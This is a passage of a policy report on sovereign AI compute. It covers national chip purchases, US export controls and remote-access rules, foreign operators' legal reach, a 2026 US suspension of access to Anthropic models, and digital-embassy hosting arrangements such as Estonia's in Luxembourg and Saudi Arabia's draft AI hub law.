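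The South Korean government is buying less than a fifth of the chips and relies on private companies to run them. It chose NHN Cloud, Kakao and Naver Cloud to operate its first batch of about 13,000. It has also given up majority ownership of a planned national AI computing centre to attract investors. Its first plan gave the public sector a 51 per cent stake, and no company bid. The government then offered private investors more than 70 per cent, and a group led by Samsung's IT services company bid.

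Nvidia has said little about deliveries. Kress did not name South Korea among the main sources of sovereign revenue in the year to January 2026, which suggests that few of the 260,000 chips had shipped by then, or that Nvidia does not count a carmaker's order as sovereign. In August, NVIDIA (2026) announced partnerships with SK Telecom, Naver and the Canadian investment company Brookfield to build Korean "sovereign AI infrastructure at gigawatt scale", but did not report how many of the earlier chips had arrived. A gigawatt would supply eight medium-sized European gigafactories at full scale. Part of the Korean infrastructure will be foreign-owned if Brookfield ends up owning the machines.

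South Korea could declare these chips easily, because Nvidia and a handful of large companies have the records. Monitoring would be harder, mainly for commercial reasons. Samsung would not want foreign inspectors to see job logs from its chip factories, and inspectors could learn little from a power meter at the gate because the factories use enormous amounts of electricity. Hyundai could train driving software in Norway if it had to, but Samsung is less likely to send data from its production lines abroad.

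A limit on training would affect the government's plans most. SK Telecom built a model called A.X K1 for a state-backed competition to produce national AI models. It uses 33 billion parameters for each token and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which implies about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about twice the level at which MIRI's agreement would ban training.

### Saudi Arabia's state-owned buyer

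Saudi Arabia buys its chips through Humain, an AI company that is owned by the state's investment fund and runs its own data centres. In May 2025 Nvidia agreed to sell Humain several hundred thousand chips over five years, starting with 18,000. In November the two companies raised the plan to as many as 600,000 over three years, in Saudi Arabia and the United States. That month the US Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000 of Nvidia's latest chips for Humain, about 6 per cent of the new total.

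Humain also planned a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia for Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. The Saudi state would therefore own machines in the United States while renting machines in Saudi Arabia to Americans. It may accept this because Humain is a business as well as a national programme.

A company like Humain might accept moving its chips elsewhere if it kept the income from them. It would probably object more strongly to a ban on large training runs, because a customer like xAI rents 500 megawatts of computing capacity partly for such runs.

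### Letters of intent and export packages

Humain has also agreed to buy chips from two other American companies, AMD and Qualcomm. The European Union has letters of intent with the same three suppliers. Such letters don't normally oblige anyone to buy or sell, and the private consortia will choose and pay for the gigafactories' chips. The letters could still help a consortium compete with Microsoft for scarce supplies. But all three suppliers, like India's, are subject to American export controls.

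The US government promotes these sales as part of its foreign policy. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme for exporting complete AI systems. Groups of companies propose a package for a foreign market, including chips, data systems, models, security and applications, and must explain who will build, own and operate the data centres. Packages that officials select can receive government loans, guarantees and diplomatic support.

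The order says the United States should spread its own AI technology, standards and governance models around the world. Washington therefore supports the sale to make the buyer rely on American technology, while the buyer may be paying for the data centre to rely less on foreigners. Both can be satisfied for a while, since a ministry gains some independence by moving its files from an American cloud to a local data centre, even one full of American chips.

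The programme could help an international agreement if Washington made inspection a condition of its loans, much as supplier countries did when they sold reactors to India. The administration seemed uninterested in September 2025, when the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected global governance of AI.

Nvidia is also helping to raise private money for AI infrastructure. In August 2026 it announced plans with six financial firms, including BlackRock, Goldman Sachs and Brookfield, to raise over $500 billion from outside investors, but the companies had not yet signed final agreements. Investors who own a data centre's chips, or have lent against them, would want compensation before anyone moved the chips or shut them down.

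### Whether the sales make sharing less likely

Nvidia could sell more chips if countries did not share data centres. Suppose three countries each need 10,000 chips for four months a year to train a model, and 2,000 for the rest of the year. They need 30,000 chips in total if each builds its own data centre, but only 14,000 if they share one and take turns training. The three governments might spend the savings on a bigger data centre, but Nvidia cannot count on that. India already seems to have many idle chips, which a shared scheme might have used better.

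Governments could bargain harder with chipmakers by buying together. According to the NVIDIA call, the five largest cloud companies account for slightly more than half of its data-centre revenue, and Google and Amazon design chips of their own. Thirty governments buying small clusters separately have much less bargaining power than Google, but together they could demand a discount or pay somebody to design an alternative.

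Once a country has its own data centre, the centre's owners, its operator and local politicians all have reasons to keep it, which makes relocation harder. Having several owners matters less for declarations and inspections. South Korea, for example, could pass one law requiring all five buyers to report their chips.

Many governments wanted domestic computing before Nvidia began selling it as sovereign AI. India was concerned about strategic autonomy before Nvidia was founded. The EU set up the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking in 2018, and Germany and France launched Gaia-X soon afterwards to reduce European dependence on American cloud providers. Britain announced a national AI supercomputer in Bristol two months before Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors about the sovereign opportunity.

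Nvidia also sells to shared projects. Its chips run JUPITER, which the European Union and Germany funded together, and it says 35 more supercomputers with its technology are in development across Europe. For now, Nvidia has little need to discourage sharing to maintain its sales. NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'* quotes Kress describing "demand far exceeding supply" in November 2026, so if Portugal did not want a chip, Nvidia could sell it to another buyer.

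Nvidia has probably made national programmes bigger and faster, but there is little public evidence that it has persuaded any government to reject a shared site. Procurement records would be better evidence than speeches, since they might show, for instance, that a ministry dropped plans for a joint data centre after Nvidia offered earlier delivery to a national one. Spain and Portugal would be a good test case because they have considered both a joint bid and separate sites. If Nvidia offered them the same prices and delivery dates either way, it would be hard to blame the company for their failure to agree.

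In January 2025 Nvidia attacked a Biden administration rule that would have capped the number of advanced chips most countries could import, and the Trump administration abandoned the rule that May. The caps would have applied to Saudi Arabia and Singapore but not to South Korea or 17 other partners. They would have restricted a shared site in Singapore as well as a national one, so Nvidia's opposition does not show which kind of site it preferred.

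Nvidia's position on tracking and remote control bears more directly on an AI agreement. In 2025 some members of Congress proposed that exported chips should be able to verify their location. In response, Nvidia argued in an August blog post against built-in "kill switches" and backdoors, saying that hackers could exploit them and that they would damage trust in American technology. By December it had developed optional software that let customers check where their chips were. Such software could support a declaration, or monitoring that the owner accepts. Plan A's "continue" messages would require the kind of remote control that Nvidia opposes, whether the chips were at a shared site or a national one. Many of Nvidia's government customers would probably agree with it, since few ministries want to pay for a sovereign data centre that a foreign government can switch off.

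## Foreign operators and chip suppliers behind domestic data centres

A foreign government can disrupt a data centre in another country even if the chips have no kill switch. It can give orders to the company that runs the machines, or forbid its own companies to sell chips and AI models to users there. A state that builds at home gains legal authority over the site, but it needs its own operator, models and chips to escape these forms of foreign control.

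### Who runs the data centres

In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) used public sources up to the third quarter of 2024 to identify 775 existing or planned data-centre projects outside the United States. These projects span 123 countries and are worth about $360 billion. Few disclose how many chips they have, so Richardson and colleagues use investment as a rough measure of capacity. They count a company as an operator if it runs the data centre or provides cloud services from it.

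| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI project value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese, including in China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than a fifth of the projects in the sample, but those projects made up almost half (48 per cent) of the total value. No operator was identified for 36 per cent of the value, which is the main weakness of the data. Excluding that part raises the American share to 75 per cent (48 ÷ 64). If domestic companies ran all of it, their share rises from 11 to 47 per cent and the American share stays at 48 per cent.

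The 75 per cent figure is probably too high. Richardson and colleagues started from a list of well-known operators, ten American, twelve Chinese and only four from elsewhere, so they could more easily miss a Polish or Korean operator than Amazon. They also found over $10 billion of projects in countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa with no identifiable American or Chinese operator, which fits the role of local companies like Yotta and Naver. But some planned projects had not announced an operator, and American companies could still win those contracts.

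Richardson and colleagues also estimate how much of the world's compute the US government could claim authority over, either because it is on American soil or because an American company operates it:

54% on US soil + (46% elsewhere × 48% with American operators) = 76%

The 54 per cent comes from an estimate of large cloud data centres of all kinds. Epoch AI's newer figures for AI compute put 72 per cent in the United States and about 18 per cent outside both the United States and China. If American companies operate 56 per cent of that 18 per cent, then about 82 per cent of AI compute is either in the United States or run by American companies elsewhere. This is a rough figure, because it combines an AI chip count from 2026 with a sample of projects that ended in 2024.

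A legal claim is also weaker than control because, as Richardson and colleagues point out, a government may still need the company's cooperation and an agreement with the host country. Some operators know little about what their customers do. The American list includes Equinix, which mostly rents space and power to customers who install their own servers. It could report how much electricity a customer uses, but often not which jobs the customer's chips are running.

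### Reaching data through the operator

The best-known American law for obtaining data held abroad is the CLOUD Act (the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act) of 2018, which grew out of a dispute with Microsoft. In 2013 a judge in New York issued a warrant for a customer's emails in a drug investigation. Microsoft stored the emails in Dublin and refused to hand them over, arguing that an American warrant did not apply to data in Ireland. An appeals court agreed in 2016. The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018, but Congress passed the CLOUD Act before the judges ruled, and prosecutors obtained a new warrant.

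Under the CLOUD Act, a cloud provider subject to US jurisdiction must produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it stores the data. Prosecutors generally need a warrant to obtain the contents of a customer's files, which requires convincing a judge that the files probably contain evidence of a crime. The provider can ask the court to cancel the order if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and disclosure could break the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States, such as Britain or Australia. For other countries, the provider must rely on the court's general willingness to consider foreign law.

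If an American company operates a data centre in Warsaw for Polish ministries and businesses, American prosecutors could demand a fraud suspect's files from it without asking a Polish court. A ministry can protect stored files by encrypting them and keeping the keys, so the operator could hand over only unreadable data. Protecting files during computation is harder because chips normally need readable data. Some newer chips, including the H100, can process it in a protected area that the operator cannot read.

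Microsoft's French legal director told a Senate inquiry in Paris in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent. He added that this had not happened so far.

The CLOUD Act lets prosecutors obtain evidence for particular investigations, but not monitor a power meter continuously or stop a training run. Congress could use the same authority over American companies to require more, such as making Amazon report every training run above a certain size on its machines in any country. Richardson and colleagues cite proposals for operators to keep records, check AI companies' claims about their use of compute and enforce regulations. Under such rules, the US government could monitor part of another state's compute without sending an inspector, though the host could pass a law forbidding the operator to report.

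Governments can use sanctions to stop a service altogether, even when the customer and the supplier are both based in other countries. In July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft, a US company, then suspended Nayara's email and other services, although Nayara argued that neither Indian nor American law required this. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them.

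An Indian provider with no business in Europe would have had little reason to comply. A domestic operator therefore gives a state real protection. The IndiaAI Mission gets some of this protection through companies like Yotta, and the EU gets some through its rules on who may control a gigafactory. Neither programme has a comparable substitute for American chips. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project for which they had chip information.

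### Caps for most of the world

The US government made that dependence explicit in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which Nvidia opposed. The rule divided countries into three groups. Eighteen partners, including France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, could buy advanced chips without a national limit. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes would normally get none. All other countries faced a cap on how much advanced chip capacity they could import.

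The cap used a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so its score is 15,832. Each capped country could import 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 49,900 H100s

A capped country could obtain chips beyond its cap in several ways. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per company did not count towards it. A government could double its country's allowance by signing an agreement with Washington. A company from a capped country could also apply for a special status that would let it install up to about 320,000 H100s in one country by the end of 2027, if it met American security standards.

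Large American cloud companies with approved status could build in capped countries if they kept at least half of their AI compute in the United States, at least three-quarters in the United States and its 18 partners combined, and no more than 7 per cent in any one capped country. A company with two million H100-equivalents could therefore have put 140,000 in Poland, nearly three times Poland's own basic allowance, which gave Poland a reason to let an American company operate its compute.

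India, Switzerland, Singapore and 17 of the EU's 27 members, including Poland, Portugal, Austria and Estonia, were in the capped group. Portugal could not have filled a 75,000-chip gigafactory from its basic allowance, while neighbouring Spain had no cap. The IndiaAI Mission's 45,000 chips would have used up most of India's allowance if they were all H100s. Even a shared international site in Geneva would have needed American permission to grow beyond the Swiss limit.

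On the day of the announcement, Henna Virkkunen and the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, objected that Washington should see the Union as an economic opportunity, not a security risk. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect (Star Tribune, *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*). But Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, argues that other countries had already learned from the rule that the United States was willing and able to control their access to compute. She notes that even close allies have called for alternatives to American compute.

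### Deals first, then new licences

The administration planned to negotiate with each country separately, according to Capacity Media's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware*. Hours after it rescinded the rule, Nvidia and AMD announced their Saudi deals. The United Arab Emirates got a plan for up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, while its basic cap under the rule would have allowed 50,000 over three years. In return, both Gulf states reportedly had to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar they invested at home, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*.

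In early 2026 the Commerce Department considered applying similar terms worldwide. Under its draft, buyers of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would get quick approval. Buyers of bigger clusters would have to disclose how they used the machines and admit American inspectors. Anyone wanting 200,000 or more chips in one country would also have to invest in the United States, and the buyer's government would have to give security assurances. A European gigafactory of the minimum size would have been subject to inspections. The department withdrew the draft in March.

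In January 2026, Washington began to consider sales of H200-level chips to China case by case, where it would previously have refused most of them. Exporters had to identify their customers' remote users in certain countries of concern, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified* (2026).

The Diffusion Rule's formal replacement, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Its limit on renting out computing power applies to any data centre worldwide that remotely provides more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s, to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that companies cannot avoid this limit by spreading the work over linked sites.

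| Country | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | New rule, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, South Korea | No national cap | No licence needed because of destination |
| India, Switzerland, Poland, Portugal | About 50,000 H100s to the end of 2027, with exceptions | No licence needed because of destination |
| Singapore, Malaysia | The same cap | Licence needed, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States |
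| United Arab Emirates | The same cap | Licence needed, unless every party has prior approval |

India and Switzerland now get better treatment than in January 2025, and Singapore arguably gets worse. A data centre takes two to four years to plan and build, so a government that chose its suppliers under the first set of rules could open its site under the third or fourth.

The new rule also affects chips already installed. If a data centre abroad later rents more than the permitted amount to Chinese companies, it needs a new American authorisation, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already do this have 90 days to get a licence or risk losing future supplies.

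The legal basis for the US rule on remote access to advanced chips is uncertain. American officials had advised that selling computing time was not itself an export, because no chip or software reached the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that they had also supported a bill to extend their powers over remote access, apparently because they thought their existing powers were insufficient. A court might therefore narrow the rule, but data centre operators that want more chips may be reluctant to sue.

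As under the Diffusion Rule, American operators get easier terms. Companies headquartered in the United States need no licence in the five countries if they file monthly reports. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies in Singapore, said in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* that the rule would affect buyers of chips, including sovereign AI projects, more than those who rented from an American cloud. A Malaysian ministry that wants to depend less on the United States by owning its chips now needs American permission to buy them, but it can rent from Microsoft without permission.

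### The June 2026 ban on foreign users

Foreign users lost access to American AI models more suddenly than they could lose chips. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

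The order came in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and cited laws on civilian technology that could have intelligence uses, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic said the government was worried about a method Amazon researchers had reported for bypassing Fable's safeguards. The company argued that the method had found only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

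The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added a safeguard and agreed to work with the government on future models. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Lutnick reserved the right to impose them again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request.

The disruption was small, since Fable 5 had been available for only three days, but the reaction abroad was strong. In *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, Key (2026) warned that even close allies could lose, without notice, technology their public services relied on. India had joined Anthropic's cyber defence programme only weeks earlier. The chief executive of an Indian security company called the ban a "wake-up call" in *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign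 AI* (Das and Aryan, 2026). But the Indian government already wanted to increase the IndiaAI Mission's budget before the ban, so the ban cannot have been its original motive.

A domestic data centre would not have restored India's access to Fable 5, because Anthropic doesn't give customers a copy of the model. India would have needed another model, such as one of Sarvam's or a Chinese model that anyone may download. Domestic chips would let a government keep running the substitute even if foreign cloud companies also withdrew.

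Losing chip supplies would take longer to cause harm, because installed chips keep working until they fail. Hospitals and tax offices might notice nothing for months. But if world capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, a country without new chips would lose about 70 per cent of its share of world compute in one year and more than 90 per cent in two.

Fear of a cut-off is therefore a good reason to keep essential services on domestic machines with downloaded models, but a weaker reason to build a national frontier programme, which would need a new shipment of American chips every year or two. Singh and Sengupta warn that even a model developed at home can become dependent on foreigners again through updates and links to outside services.

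American diplomats reject the idea that the United States has a kill switch. TechCentral's *After Anthropic ban, US battles 'kill switch' backlash* reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave them arguments against it in a cable of 16 July. The cable described a temporary pause on narrow uses as very different from a kill switch. It also promoted American AI infrastructure with the words "They build it. It's yours." On 16 November, the Commerce Department announced that owners of such infrastructure might need a new licence if they changed customers.

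### Inspection in return for chips

The same dependence could help an international agreement. A supplier can refuse chips to a data centre that doesn't report how many it has or admit inspectors, and this doesn't require moving any chips out of the country. The November rule already works partly this way. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if a data centre withholds information about its customers, its supplier must assume that it serves forbidden ones.

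Southeast Asian governments have mostly accepted this. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his government knew exactly how data centres in the country used advanced chips and could help American officials check, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. American officials had already visited the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed for such a check in June 2025. Malaysia told its operators to comply. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reported that Malaysia's trade minister had said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, two of the main facts that a declared facility would have to report.

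These governments have strong reasons to cooperate. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, most of which would be worth little without chips. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) quotes a statement in which Singapore stressed its reputation and the rule of law. Wong said Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but will act against companies that use Singapore to evade them. This distinction matters for sovereignty because Singapore's government decides how to arrange the checks that American officials get.

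The European Union would find the same demand harder to accept. To comply with the US rule, a supplier might ask a gigafactory's operator for records of its customer checks, but the tender requires the operator to keep data about its core activities in the Union. A short certificate stating that no Chinese-controlled company rents more than the equivalent of 750 H100s might satisfy both sides. The EU probably would not accept regular visits by American inspectors, especially from the department that cut off European users of Fable 5.

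Whether such checks count as governance or domination depends partly on who can change the terms. The philosopher Philip Pettit uses "domination" for power that someone can exercise over others at will, even if they never do. The power Lutnick kept in his letter fits that description, because he restored access but reserved the right to withdraw it, and foreign users had no say in either decision. S&P Global (2026) reports that the export-control official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that other government departments had not reviewed the June order and did not need to.

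States sometimes accept this kind of dependence. Key notes that Britain relies on American technical support for its Trident nuclear missiles. Britain could hardly afford such a system alone, and it has trusted the United States as an ally for decades. India admitted nuclear inspectors in return for reactors and fuel, but it negotiated which buildings they could enter. Few governments have either Britain's trust in Washington or India's bargaining power.

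Using the threat often would also weaken it. *The Indian Express' Best of Both Sides* argues that American gatekeeping will push developers towards China's open models and cooperation with Europe or Japan. Replacing the chips would take much longer than replacing the models, but each cut-off makes the expense easier for a finance minister to justify. Egan recommends that the United States offer partners technical safeguards for their privacy, and useful AI applications so that they want less frontier compute of their own.

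American export rules would need big changes before they could support a safety agreement. They aim to limit China's access to compute, but even a Chinese company could rent chips totalling just under the 12 million TPP limit and complete 10²⁴ operations, the level at which MIRI's ban would apply, in about 15 days. An American or French company could do the same with any number of chips without breaking any rule. The reporting system is more useful than the limit because suppliers and data centres are learning to count chips in a common unit and find out who uses them.

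The supplier countries could make the system more acceptable by running it together. Chip production depends on Taiwan's factories and on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips. If the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands agreed on published conditions, they could guarantee supply to any buyer that met them, and no single minister could end it. An international agency could do the inspections and tell the suppliers only whether a site had passed. The United States would also have to open its own data centres to the same inspectors.

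## Digital embassies and other hosting that states have accepted

Some states have already moved government computing abroad to protect their independence. The best-known arrangement is the digital embassy, in which a host country houses another state's computing or data and agrees to leave it under that state's law. Estonia set up the first one in Luxembourg, and Monaco later made a similar agreement there. Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and Switzerland now want to host other countries' AI systems on comparable terms.

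### Estonia's backup in Luxembourg

Estonia keeps its land, population and business registers in digital form. It borders Russia, lost its independence to the Soviet Union in 1940 and suffered a large cyberattack in 2007. If an attacker destroyed the servers in Tallinn, the state might be unable to prove who owned which house. In June 2017 the prime ministers of Estonia and Luxembourg therefore signed an agreement that let Estonia keep servers in a data centre in Luxembourg.

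ERR News' *Estonian government approves setting up data embassy in Luxembourg* describes the embassy's contents as copies of the country's important databases and registers. Euronews (2019) reports that the embassy is just a room of servers. Such records take up little space. If Estonia held 10 megabytes on each of its roughly 1.3 million residents, the total would be 13 terabytes, which fits on one large hard disk.

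States can accept hosting a backup abroad, like Estonia's digital embassy in Luxembourg, much more easily than hosting an AI cluster there. Estonia kept its original registers when it copied them, so if Luxembourg seized the servers, Estonia could put another copy somewhere else. But if Estonia sent 10,000 AI chips to Luxembourg, it would have 10,000 fewer at home.

Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017) is the bill with which Luxembourg's government sought approval for its agreement with Estonia, and it includes the agreement's full text. No Luxembourg official may enter the premises without permission from Estonia's representative, except in a fire or other dangerous emergency, when permission is presumed. Luxembourg may not search or seize the premises, the equipment or the data. Estonia may encrypt its communications and send them by diplomatic courier. Luxembourg must protect the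 site as well as it protects its own sites, which, according to the bill's explanatory memorandum, means meeting NATO's standards for physical security.

The room that houses Estonia's data centre is part of Luxembourg, which has promised not to use its powers there. Siim Sikkut, then the Estonian government's chief information officer, overstated the legal position when he told Euronews that "it's our territory, our jurisdiction." Under the memorandum, the data centre is not legally an embassy, and the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the 1961 treaty that protects embassies, does not apply to it. International and EU law govern the agreement, and Luxembourg's law fills the gaps. The agreement protects only property and data, so Luxembourg's police could arrest an Estonian engineer on the way to work.

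Estonia wanted its own agreement because it was unclear whether a host country would have to treat a rack of servers like a consulate. Laura Kask, a lawyer who worked for the Estonian government, says in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* that Estonia did not want to be the first to test the question in court.

Luxembourg can still cut the power to Estonia's digital embassy. Its government owns the building, while an Estonian agency looks after the embassy's security, according to a case study by OECD OPSI, the OECD's public-sector innovation observatory. The agreement obliges Luxembourg to provide the premises "in full working condition" but has no other terms on electricity. If Luxembourg switched the servers off, Estonia could take the dispute to three arbitrators, but appointing them could alone take more than three months. A delay that Estonia can tolerate for a backup would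 be too long for a hospital that relied on an AI model in the same room.

Either country can end the agreement with 24 months' notice. If nobody can identify an authorised representative of Estonia, as might happen under occupation, Luxembourg must guard the servers and data as it does its own archives and release them only to a legal representative of the Estonian state.

Governments can quickly change their minds about storing data abroad, as Ukraine did in 2022. Its parliament relaxed the rules on cloud storage days before Russia's full-scale invasion that February, and ministries then copied important registers to foreign data centres. For a state that expects missile attacks, keeping data at home may be riskier than storing it abroad.

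### From records to AI

The World Economic Forum wants to extend digital embassies to AI. *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI* (Digital Watch, 2026) records a session at the Forum's annual meeting in Davos where Gobind Singh Deo, Malaysia's digital minister, made the economic case. Data centres need a lot of electricity and often water, which some countries don't have to spare. He argued that a country cannot import its neighbour's rivers or power grid, so it should consider putting its data centre in the neighbour's territory. Malaysia is promoting itself as a host with energy, water and quick approvals.

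Companies have already done something similar. When Singapore stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022, partly because of their electricity use, many companies built across the strait in the Malaysian state of Johor instead. But a government that moves its computing abroad because it lacks power at home will find it hard to bring the chips back if it falls out with the host country.

Alexandre Fasel, state secretary at the Swiss foreign ministry, wants a common framework so that each pair of countries does not have to start from scratch. He compared it to the Vienna Convention and expected hosts to compete for guests. Switzerland would offer its neutrality, which also makes it an obvious candidate to host joint AI projects that need a neutral site. It would also offer access to Apertus, an open Swiss language model, and to a supercomputer in Lugano through an international network.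 But a guest that used the Lugano machine would be borrowing Swiss compute, and Switzerland would decide how much it got.

Cathy Li, who leads the Forum's AI centre, said that many countries keep training and training data at home but allow inference, the running of finished models, to take place abroad. This is awkward for an agreement such as MIRI's, which limits training much more strictly than inference, because states are most willing to send abroad the work that inspectors worry about least. The distinction is also hard to maintain because many AI chips can do both. A cluster that Malaysia hosted for inference could be used to train a model the next day.

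The Forum has not yet settled the terms. Li and Mueller (2026), in *Shared infrastructure can enable sovereign AI*, ask which country's rules apply when laws conflict, who may physically enter the site, and how audits and exit arrangements can continue to show that the host is trustworthy. The Forum planned to present a draft framework in Jeddah in April 2026 and consult on it for a year. Even the finished framework would only be a template, so Malaysia and each guest would still have to agree whose police could enter and what would happen in a power shortage. Neither official at Davos named a government that had agreed to send an AI cluster.

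### Saudi Arabia's three kinds of hub

Saudi Arabia has gone further and drafted a Global AI Hub Law, which its communications regulator, CST (2025), opened to public comment from 14 April to 14 May 2025. The law would create three kinds of hub, each either a whole data centre or a separate part of one.

A *private hub* would belong to a foreign government. *Shaping the future of data sovereignty*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, describes all three kinds of hub as data embassies, but the private hub is the closest to Estonia's. It would go further than the Luxembourg agreement by protecting staff, as Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* explains. The guest government would need a bilateral agreement with Saudi Arabia setting out the details.

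In an *extended hub*, a company would run the machines under the guest country's law, and the guest government would have to guarantee the company's conduct. The arrangement would also require a bilateral agreement. India could, for example, choose Yotta to run an Indian hub near Riyadh.

A *virtual hub* would be an ordinary commercial service run by a provider in Saudi Arabia. The customer's data and software would come under the law of the customer's home country, whose courts could order the provider to hand over files. Saudi authorities would enforce those orders but could intervene if they reasonably believed that the hosted material harmed the kingdom or interfered in another state's affairs. This exception might worry a foreign newspaper that criticised the Saudi government.

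| | Estonia in Luxembourg | Private hub | Extended hub | Virtual hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law for the data | Estonian in practice; Luxembourg cannot enforce its own | Guest's, under a bilateral agreement | Guest's | Customer's home country's |
| When the host may enter | With permission, which it may presume in emergencies | In emergencies | In emergencies, unless otherwise agreed | Probably as at other Saudi data centres |
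| Who can cut the power | Luxembourg, as landlord | Saudi Arabia, which promises resources | Saudi Arabia or the operator | Saudi Arabia or the provider |
| Time to leave | 24 months | Set by the bilateral agreement | Set by the bilateral agreement | At least 120 days |
| Status | Signed in 2017 | Draft published in 2025 | Draft published in 2025 | Draft published in 2025 |

Saudi Arabia could interpret "emergency" more broadly than Luxembourg. Bird & Bird's *KSA* (2025) says that Saudi authorities could enter a private hub because of a fire or a national emergency. A government can declare a national emergency for political reasons, so the guest state would have to define the term in its bilateral agreement.

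The draft also lets the Saudi Council of Ministers end any arrangement to protect national security or because the two countries no longer have diplomatic relations. Saudi Arabia cut relations with neighbouring Qatar on 5 June 2017 and did not restore them until 2021. According to Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025), the bilateral agreement would determine how long a private or extended hub kept its privileges after termination. A careful guest country would ask for at least two years, since the Carnegie estimates suggest that replacing the site could take about that long or longer. The 120 days allowed for a virtual hub might be long enough to copy the data but not to build a replacement.

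It is unclear whether the law is in force. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* still described it as a draft in May 2026. In August, the Saudi communications ministry (MCIT) advertised the hubs as "formalized through the new Global AI Hub Law" in *KSA's National Service Catalogue for AI Data Centers* (2026). The catalogue promises guest governments "full sovereignty and diplomatic immunity", a response to land requests in under two months, and fixed electricity prices for 15 years, though a fixed price does not guarantee supply. It names no government that has signed up.

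Saudi Arabia seems less keen to store its own data abroad than to host data for other countries. National Law Review's *Saudi Arabia Proposes Significant Data Protection Changes* (2026) reports a proposal to require organisations covered by the country's data protection law to store personal data within the kingdom. The rule might still allow copies abroad, but if every government took the same position, the Saudi hubs would have few customers.

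### Emirati chips in New York

The clearest example of AI compute abroad comes from a company and has no diplomatic protection. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) reports that Core42, part of Abu Dhabi's G42, is expanding a site in New York State from 18 to 60 megawatts and has leased another 20 megawatts in Minneapolis. At the power use that Syed and colleagues give for a small H100 cluster, 60 megawatts could power about 26,000 to 38,000 chips, as many as a medium-sized European gigafactory needs in its first phase.

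American law applies at these sites, American police can enter with a warrant, and an American utility supplies the electricity. Abu Dhabi has reasons to accept this, since Core42 earns money there and investing in the United States may help the Emirates keep their access to American chips. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that the Gulf gains autonomy over time by building into America's compute. That may be right, but for now the arrangement gives Washington control over both the chip supply and the buildings.

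The Emirates can accept this arrangement partly because they also have large data centres at home. A country whose only cluster was in New York would be in a much weaker position.

### The drone strikes of 1 March

American companies are building large AI data centres in the Gulf, so American policymakers have begun to consider hosting from the position of the country whose computing is abroad. In August 2026 Brookings published the first paper of a nine-month project on the security of such sites, with funding from Google's charitable arm, Google.org. The paper begins with the events of 1 March 2026, when Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East in response to an American military operation. The attacks damaged the buildings and interrupted the power, and water from the fire suppression systems caused further damage. Iranian state media said that the Revolutionary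 Guards had targeted the site in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence work.

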